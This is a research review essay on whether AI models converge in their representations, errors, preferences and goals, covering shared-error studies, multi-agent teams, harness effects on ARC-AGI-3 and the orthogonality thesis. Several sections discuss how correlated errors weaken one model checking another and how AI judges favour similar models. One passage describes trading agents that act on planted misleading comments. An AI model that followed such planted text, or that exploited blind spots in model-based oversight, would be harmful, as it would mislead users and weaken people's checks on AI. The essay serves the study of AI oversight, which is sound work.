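Another result fits poorly with the idea that models become alike by getting closer to the truth. The models were more similar on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). Both figures are above the overall 0.612, probably in part because each group has only about 200 problems and CKA tends to rise with fewer inputs. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar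 ways, while other subjects have several. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test.

Usama and Chang also asked whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's activity predicted whether another model would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing this information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the test. They think language models share a way of encoding their inputs more than a way of reasoning about them, but they do not claim to have refuted the Platonic hypothesis.

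### Proofs for idealised worlds

Huh and colleagues supported their hypothesis with a proof for a simplified world. It concerns models that learn to distinguish things that occur together from things paired at random. The best such model gives two things, *a* and *b*, a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose waves appear in 10% of scenes, gulls in 5%, and both in 2%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in 0.5% of scenes, so they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 4. If every scene has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies are the same in pictures and text, so a model trained on either learns the same similarities.

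Real pictures and texts do not contain exactly the same information. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and any description of watching a solar eclipse leaves out part of the experience. Huh and colleagues accept that models trained on different information cannot fully converge.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, with Randall Balestriero, 2026) presents the hypothesis as a theorem about a different kind of model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). JEPAs learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view of it. According to the theorem, JEPAs trained separately on pictures and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if each pair of views shows the same scene, such as two people's descriptions of one photograph. A rotation leaves all distances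 unchanged, so both CKA and the neighbour measure would be 1.

PyTorchKR's *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, lists the theorem's assumptions. The world has a finite number of scenes, and no two scenes produce the same picture or text. Training has reached the best possible solution for the full distribution of data, and this solution is unique apart from rotation. The assumption that each scene produces different text is unrealistic for captions, since "a dog on a beach" describes countless scenes. The theorem's result depends largely on the assumption of a unique solution, because two learners given the same problem must agree if it has only one solution and both find it. The proof does not establish this uniqueness for the training objective used in the experiments.

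The experiments still help show what makes models alike. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters reached an alignment of 0.184 with a vision model on the Wikipedia test, which is low but higher than the 0.154 reached by a language model with 72 billion parameters. When trained on the same texts, a JEPA needed 42 times fewer examples than next-token prediction to reach the same alignment. However, a program that used a vision model wrote most of the captions in the JEPA's training data, so the text may have carried over some of that model's representations. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison depends on this text.

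LeCun takes the results to mean that the choice of training pairs matters, not just scale. If he is right, models could differ for a long time because their developers train them differently, even if they all keep getting larger.

### From a shared picture to abilities and goals

Even if two models represented the world in the same way, their abilities might differ. Chen and colleagues argue that abilities also depend on how a model can access what it has read. A model may represent Newton, apples and 1666 as closely related but be unable to recall a single detail from a text it read ten million tokens earlier.

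A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a record of every token, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model compresses the text into a memory of fixed size. Suppose a text lists a million names, each with a random 20-bit code. Storing all the codes takes 20 million bits, so a memory of 2 million bits can hold at most a tenth of this information, however well the model represents the world. In one small experiment, a model with a fixed memory of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact retrievals wrong. It made no errors after the researchers added a single transformer-style layer, but they note that the two versions did not use equal resources, because the extra layer also adds memory.

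The limits apply to models that cannot use tools or write out their reasoning. A system that can search its documents does not need to hold all the codes in its own memory. Chen and colleagues also conjecture that developers will adopt designs that combine both kinds of memory, because these are cheaper to run for a given level of ability. If they are right, models' abilities may still become more alike, for economic reasons.

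Two models can have the same representations but opposite goals. Suppose both represent each possible action by the same list of numbers, *z*, but one scores actions by *w* · *z*, a weighted sum of these numbers, and the other by −*w* · *z*. Every measure of representational alignment gives 1 because their representations are identical, yet the models rank the actions in opposite order.

Goals can affect what a model learns to represent. A system that never needs to distinguish colours may not encode them, so very different goals could lead to different representations. Inferring similar goals from similar representations is much less reliable, because an accurate picture of the world is useful for almost any goal. The three causes that Huh and colleagues propose would also push models with opposite goals towards the same picture.

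## Whether different models give the same answers and make the same mistakes

Two models can represent the world differently and still give the same answers, and for most practical purposes the answers matter more. If a company asks a second model to check the first one's work, the check helps only when the second model doesn't make the same mistakes. Most evidence on this comes from multiple-choice exams, where researchers can easily see whether two models chose the same answer.

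### Agreement that comes from accuracy

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. On a test with ten options per question, two unrelated models that each get 90% right agree on about 81% of the questions, while two that each get 50% right agree on about 28%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

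CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means two models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. Two models that agree on 90% of the questions have a CAPA of 0.47 if both are 90% accurate, but 0.86 if both are 50% accurate. An older measure, error consistency, was based only on whether both models were wrong, whereas CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that narrowly prefers A to B does not count as the opposite of one that narrowly prefers B to A.

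Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two benchmarks and compared the models within each group. They excluded pairs from the same developer because a company's models often share an origin. CAPA, which measures how similar models' mistakes are after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy, was higher in the more accurate groups, so better models made more similar mistakes.

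The correction assumes that unrelated models fail on a random selection of questions, but some questions are harder than others. Suppose 80% of the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and each model has an even chance on the rest. Two such models would be 90% accurate and have a CAPA of 0.24, even though their results on any given question are independent. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain much of the trend. That is reassuring, but a baseline for each question would be a better safeguard.

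### When both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at wrong answers and measured how often two models chose the same one. They used results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
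| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair agreed more often than if the models had chosen at random. Kim and colleagues looked for model features that predicted agreement. On Helm, accuracy mattered most. Their formula predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds five points, while a shared company adds about seven and a shared base architecture about eight.

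Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If a question about the capital of Australia offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin, a model with no information about Australia might pick any of them, but one with a little information that gets it wrong will probably pick Sydney. If 70% of wrong answers are Sydney and the other two cities get 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 54% of the time, rather than the 33% expected from random choice. This could also help explain why more accurate models agree more, since partial knowledge rules out the implausible answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth.

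*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 failed on 160 of them. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one on a typical question. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Such questions may be very misleading, or the answer key may be wrong.

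A newer analysis, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), does use a baseline for each question. To judge whether two models share more errors than expected, it estimates from the remaining models how often two wrong answers to that question match. Among cases where at least one model of a pair was wrong on GPQA Diamond, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. Four pairs are too few to show what is typical, and the share is bound to be low if one model is much more accurate than the other. But someone who wants a second model as an independent check can evidently do much better than choosing one at random.

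### What shared errors cost

Suppose five models each give the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong only when at least three of them happen to fail together:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose half of each model's errors are common to all five. On 5% of the questions, every model is wrong. On the rest, the models err independently, and wrong answers outvote the correct one only about once in 800 questions, so the vote is wrong about 5.1% of the time. If the five models are identical, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and paying for more than one gains nothing. Adding voters would nearly eliminate the vote's errors if all the models' errors were independent, but it could never bring the error rate below 5% if half were shared.

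A majority vote among better models can be wrong more often than one among weaker models if the better models share more of their mistakes. If five models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If five better models are each wrong 5% of the time but all five share four-fifths of their errors, the majority is wrong 4% of the time. For anyone who uses only one model, the more accurate one is still the better choice.

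Shared errors also affect tests in which one model marks another's answers, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge others without an answer key, and found that judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy explained part of this, since the similar models were often more accurate, but the pattern remained after the researchers corrected for it. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

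Differences between models are also useful in training, because a weaker model can supply information that a stronger one lacks. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models generally improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes.

Researchers worry about monoculture in hiring, meaning that many decisions depend on the same model or on very similar ones. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms were hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

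A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, had less discouraging results. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the lost diversity. Applicants who found a job also got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the few applicants it rated highly had many offers to choose from.

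### Correlated traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to financial markets. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, every sensible trader should buy it, and there is nothing wrong with traders agreeing about that. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value explains, and compared what was left, such as reactions to recent trends. If these leftover trades have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N traders is

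ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

The second term shrinks as more traders join, but the first does not. In an experiment with seven language models and 64 trading scenarios, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. Averaging ten unrelated models would have reduced it to 0.002.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, but whether both models came from the same company made no clear difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate observations would be.

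Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents. The more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower estimate. The agents now made prices less accurate, and when they were the only traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

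This shows that agents which improve a market when their information is good can damage it when they all act on the same false information. It is less direct evidence that better models make a market riskier. Apart from the random traders, all the agents in each simulated market used the same language model, so the simulation could not show whether mixing models would be safer. The comments also told the agents what to do, and an agent that follows bad advice loses money whether or not others follow it too. The claim in the paper's title combines two findings, that capability increases correlation and that correlated mistakes are harmful. Both are plausible, but whether more capable models make a market riskier also depends on whether they are harder to fool.

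*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) builds a theory of expert services on Kim and Goel's results. Once AI can cheaply write an impressive legal memo, the memo no longer proves that a firm is competent. The firm can instead promise to pay if its work is wrong. But the client has to prove the failure, and a reviewer who uses the same model as the firm may overlook the same error. If a client could normally prove 85% of failures, the firm would have to promise at least $118,000 for a $100,000 loss to make up for the failures that go unproven. If sharing a model reduces that 85% to 51%, the firm would have to promise $196,000. It may not have that much money, and some courts would treat the amount above the loss as an unenforceable penalty.

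The theory assumes that as models improve, their individual errors disappear faster than the ones they share. That fits the leaderboard results, but neither study measured it directly, and Bauer says he has not estimated the theory's parameters. He also excludes work that a computer can check with certainty, such as a formal proof. He cites a study by Gorecki and Hardt of fifty language models on six prediction tasks, which found that the models were similar but that it was rare for all of them to reject the same person. This finding counts against the most pessimistic reading.

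### Rivers of time

Exam questions have one right answer, so they leave little room for originality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead used 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from 25 models and converted every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings would have a similarity score close to 1.

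For 79% of the requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar to each other, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a range of phone cases "with bold, eye-catching" designs, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

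These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how high two answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they now describe this only as a reference for the scale. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of the original answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request in the same style.

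Some of the similarity remains, since the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* passed a similarity score of 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that the metaphors about time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. In the original data, they found a river in 90% of the answers, weaving in only 3%, and many rarer images. This corrects the description but gives little reason to think the models are more imaginative. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

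The larger problem is the lack of a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps most people would if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues do cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers on other creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

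Simple changes to the request can restore some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 newer models, for example, to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and many more answers were too obscure to classify. The new wordings also increased the variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models. Models that all avoid the most obvious image, such as a river, may still choose the same next one.

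### Whether stated preferences converge

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models also come to want the same things. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They repeated each question with the options in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities, one number for each outcome, that would reproduce the choices. In their formula, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

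Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

Such utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The larger models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities. They call this "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from training on overlapping data.

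Noise in the measurements could explain at least part of the trend. Weak models answer less consistently, which makes the preferences they share with other models harder to detect. Suppose the true preferences of two models correlate at 0.8. If half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If only 5% is noise, it will be 0.76. Better models would then look more alike even if their underlying preferences were no more alike than those of weak models. A fair test would first correct for how consistently each model answers.

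Other researchers doubt that these utilities represent values at all. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers a modest home to a gift of books, it should also prefer a better home to the same books. They compared every version with 30 other statements and checked whether a model's preference ever weakened as the version improved. It never did in 41% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini. When the models could reason before answering, the figures rose to 59% and 74%.

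The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. But it shows that a good fit to a fixed list of choices may not carry over to slightly different ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices that seven newer models made on pairs left out of the fitting, which confirms the original finding. But the paper also reports what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that what models say they prefer is a poor guide to what they do.

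Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem in models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $300 for one chair and $200 for another, they should pay $100 to swap the second for the first, but the models' estimates were not consistent in this way. The estimates concerned other people's preferences, so the finding does not refute Mazeika and colleagues, but it is another reason not to assume that a model's choices reflect a stable set of values. Similar answers to a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that two models would pursue the same goals.

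### Why models agree

Models that answer a question correctly give the same answer, and the plausibility of some wrong answers could explain part of their agreement on errors. Neither explains why models would agree when a question has no correct answer. Bauer cites a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which models agreed more often than chance even about random strings of characters. The models must have shared some tendency, since no answer about a string was better than another.

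Shared training data is the obvious source of common habits, because most developers start from much the same internet text. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test, although neither company had announced any link. Such a close match probably means that the models have a common origin or that the records contain an error. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also become alike by learning from text that other models wrote, but they leave the cause open because companies do not publish the details of their training.

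Later training also seems to make models more similar. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with capability among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that a single model's output is less varied after preference training, which rewards the answers people rate highly. If raters everywhere like the same confident, friendly style, companies that never share data could still end up with similar assistants. Network design appears to matter less, since Goel and colleagues' early results suggest that alternatives to the transformer may not be enough to make models' errors differ.

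None of these studies can show how much each cause contributes, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. Researchers could learn more by training several models of the same design, some on the same text and others on separate collections, and giving only half of them the same preference training. If models trained on separate data still chose the same wrong answers, the likely reason would be the questions, and buying models from different companies would do little to reduce shared errors. If those models made different errors, developers could make models more diverse by varying the training data.

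## Copies, teams and populations of AI agents

Two AI agents can also come from the same model. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, called instances, at once, each with its own memory and context (the text it is working from). Humans have no close equivalent, because nobody can copy an adult along with everything that adult has learned.

How alike the instances are depends on what their operator lets vary. Token sampling differs between instances in almost every case. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with the same prompt can therefore start differently and reach different conclusions. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, doubling the temperature changes these to about 47%,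 33% and 19%.

Prompts can also differ. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) imagine one instance analysing a social crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. Two instances accumulate different memories if one works for a hospital for a year and the other for a law firm. The harness may give one instance tools that another lacks. Further training makes the most fundamental difference because it changes the weights.

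One way to decide whether two instances are the same agent is to compare their policies, the rules that determine what they do after any given history. Instances with the same weights act differently mainly because their histories differ. If one working for a law firm were given the entire record of another working for a hospital, it would continue as the other would have, apart from random variation in sampling. Further training could change how an instance responds to the same record.

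This standard treats instances as different agents as soon as their weights differ, but no single cutoff works for every purpose. The standard is too strict if the training only corrected one date, and too loose for the hospital, which would not accept the law firm's instance as a replacement unless the memory came with it. A safety tester needs to know whether results for one instance hold for another, and a difference of one sentence in their prompts can mean that they don't.

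### One model with two scores

Two instances of the same model can form systems that differ greatly in ability if they run in different harnesses. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark, which puts players into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

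| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

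These percentages depend on how efficiently a system plays, so they are not shares of games solved. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions. A system that finishes a level in 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25%.

The well-known figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in each harness, but they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other, so the score can't be divided into fixed contributions from the model and the harness.

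The model still matters. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared that score with Astra's 99.9% and so credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

OpenAI had already shown that the harness lowered Sol's score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That score is not directly comparable with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was tested on games that ARC Prize keeps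 private, where Sol had done worse than on the public ones.

A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the task. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses like this but accepts general settings available to every customer. That seems fair, since the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier without that counting as outside help.

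### Random and systematic failures

Instances can fail differently even when the weights, harness and task are the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this variation. They usually ran each model at least 30 times per question and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

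Suppose two models each pass half of a set of software tests on average. The first passes the same half on every run, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second has an even chance of passing each test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score on each test is 0.5, so its bias² and variance are both 0.25 and its incoherence is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on exam questions and programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their failures were. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were again less consistent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

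A run may be long because the model became confused early on, so long reasoning is not necessarily the cause of the incoherence. When the researchers told the models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for all but one of them, which suggests that length is at least partly a symptom of confusion.

Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as random errors become rarer. For example, if bias² falls from 40 to 4 and variance from 10 to 4, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% while total error falls from 50 to 8.

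Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their main evidence comes from tasks with a known answer, and they accept that consistent errors (bias) could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective.

Splitting error into bias and variance also shows how much copies can help each other. Averaging the answers of *E* copies divides the variance by *E* but does not change the bias. If bias² is 4 and variance is 6, six copies reduce the error from 10 to 5, and no number of copies can bring it below 4. Experiments with groups of up to 32 answers from one model confirmed the pattern. Averaging is less useful for agents that act in the world, because actions such as deleting a customer's files cannot be repeated and averaged.

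### Teams of copies and mixed teams

Different models may have different biases, so a mixed team could do better than a team of copies. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the AI industry wrongly concentrates on single models. Companies build and sell models one at a time, benchmarks rank them individually, and forecasters ask when "the" first AGI will arrive. The two philosophers expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups whose members think differently from one another. For example, most researchers believed for decades that stomach acid caused ulcers, and the correct explanation, bacterial infection, survived because a few dissenters kept working on it.

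They also argue that a model told to criticise its own work is a poor substitute for a colleague, because the critic has the same gaps in its training data. The argument is persuasive, but their evidence comes from human science and mathematical models of groups. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a team of them may be less diverse than a team of scientists.

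Several experiments support the case for mixing. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. They explain this by counting independent sources of information. If each new source has a chance α of supplying something the team is missing, the share still missing after *K* sources is at most

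(1 − α)^*K*

If each source supplies half of what is still missing (α = 0.5), two sources leave a quarter missing and four leave about 6%. Sixteen copies that reason almost identically may amount to little more than one source. The sources need not be different models. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, eight agents with different assigned personas answered 93.7% correctly by majority vote, while 16 agents with the same persona answered 89.7% correctly. All of this work used small models.

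*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent agents a team is equivalent to, however large the team grows. Its mixed teams combined models from three families, and the agents debated before giving a final answer.

| Test | Limit for copies | Limit for mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | 1.74 | 2.85 |
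| GPQA (science) | 1.24 | 1.80 |

Mixing raises the limit by roughly half, but even 30 agents from three families are worth fewer than three independent ones.

In other experiments, copies of one model usually did better than mixed teams. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested both on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how well models follow instructions. Combining several answers from the single best model did 6.6% better than a mixed team on that test, and 3.8% better on average across several benchmarks. Adding different models often lowered the average quality of the answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of ten small agents did worse than the better of the two same-model teams in six of eight comparisons, though each comparison used only 100 questions and one run.

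Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, think the results conflict because teams combine their answers in different ways. In their model, the quality of a team's final answer is

*s* × (quality of its best answer) + (1 − *s*) × (average quality)

Here *s* measures how good the team is at picking its best answer, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a mixed team's answers average 60 and its best answer averages 80, while copies of the strongest model always score 70. The mixed team scores higher on average only if *s* is above 0.5.

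The three researchers tested this on 42 tasks by comparing each team's output with that of a single Claude Opus model. A score of 0.5 means no difference. A mixed team scored 0.810 when AI judges picked its best answer, 0.496 when it took a majority vote, and 0.179 when a model blended the answers into one. A team of Opus copies scored 0.512 when judges picked the best answer. But the effects shrank by 53–67% when independent judges did the scoring, so part of the 0.810 probably reflects the preferences of the judges who picked the answers. The independent judges rated all 756 comparisons of the copies' answers as ties.

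This does not reconcile all the findings. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), which first made mixed teams popular, found that blending answers worked better than having a model pick one. Models may have become better at judging answers since then, or the paper's tasks may have suited blending.

A mixed team can also win simply because it contains a strong member. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.349 on nine optimisation tasks, compared with 0.215 for three copies of GPT-4o and 0.250 for three of Gemini. The paper did not test a team of three Claudes, although Claude was far better than the others at one task, packing circles into a space. The mixed team never scored zero on a task, while each team of copies did at least once, which is better evidence for diversity.

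### What makes a population alike or different

Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can afford it, while running another copy of a trained model takes only computing time. A company with one good agent therefore has little reason to train many different ones.

Competition can make a population even more uniform. In a simple model of selection, each kind of agent ends up with a share of the population proportional to e^(β*S*), where *S* is its performance and β is the strength of selection. If *S* is 1.0 for one kind and 0.9 for the other, the better one makes up 73% of the population when β is 10, and more than 99.99% when β is 100.

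But selection removes only the differences that affect the score. Two agents that do equally good work can keep different writing styles however strong the competition is. The formula also assumes that an agent's success does not depend on what the others do, which is often false. If most traders follow one strategy, a trader who exploits it can make money, and the profit shrinks as more traders copy the exploit. In such cases, strong competition can preserve a mixture of strategies.

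This source of diversity would disappear if the most generally intelligent system won in every role. That system could then replace all the specialists, though it might fill their roles with specialised versions of itself, much as liver cells and nerve cells in one body carry the same genes. This would require extra intelligence to remain worth the resources it uses, and a smarter system to be able to acquire whatever made its rivals successful. Some advantages, such as an old bank's customers, do not pass to a newcomer just because it understands exactly how they were won.

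Agents with different histories become less alike, especially if they keep learning. If the hospital's agent and the law firm's agent updated their weights every night from the day's work, they would soon be different models. Their owner could undo this by replacing both with the newest version, but rival companies and governments have reasons to keep their data and systems separate.

It may also become hard to count AI agents. An agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, a way to plan and a way to act. A person has all four in one body, but an AI system can get them from different places. A traveller might supply the goal, one model might look up the flights, a second might plan the trip and a third might book it. Two rival travel companies could rent the same planning model, so their agents would share one part and differ in the rest.

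The number of agents and their similarity are separate questions. A singleton is a single agent that directs world affairs. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports on a survey of 32 AI researchers on whether AI would unite or stay fragmented. About 58% expected fragmentation, most often because of competition. Another 21% expected unification, and 21% answered "both" or "neither". Roman Yampolskiy thought that shared data and the best algorithms would lead to a unified superintelligence, while Robin Hanson thought that global coordination was too hard.

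The survey is small and rather old, and we can't infer from either answer how alike the systems would be. Many rivals could all run copies of one freely available model, and a single dominant system could contain thousands of very different specialists.

### Equal intelligence and different goals

Agents could also stay different because they have different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. For example, a chess program with its scoring reversed would search for ways to lose as quickly and deeply as it had searched for ways to win.

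The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. The words "more or less" also allow for exceptions, such as a thermostat, which cannot aim to reduce poverty because it has no way to represent poverty.

The main objection comes from moral philosophy. If some things are objectively right, a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to discover them. And if nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without wanting to avoid it, highly intelligent beings should end up with similar, good goals. The second premise is weaker. A swindler may understand a victim's fears very well and use them to choose a lie that will work. A defender can reply that the swindler does not fully understand the wrong. But this makes caring part of what "understanding" means, and a system could be brilliant at planning without caring.

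Another objection is that developers train their models in similar ways, so capable models may well end up with similar goals. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because the similarity would come from the models' training, not their level of intelligence. A developer who trained a model differently could therefore produce one with different goals.

Hägele and colleagues doubt that capable models will reliably pursue any fixed goal. The measured inconsistency of real models supports this view. They also argue that systems that consistently optimise one thing are vanishingly rare among all possible systems that change over time. This argument is weaker evidence, because systems that play good chess are also vanishingly rare, and developers find them by training for chess.

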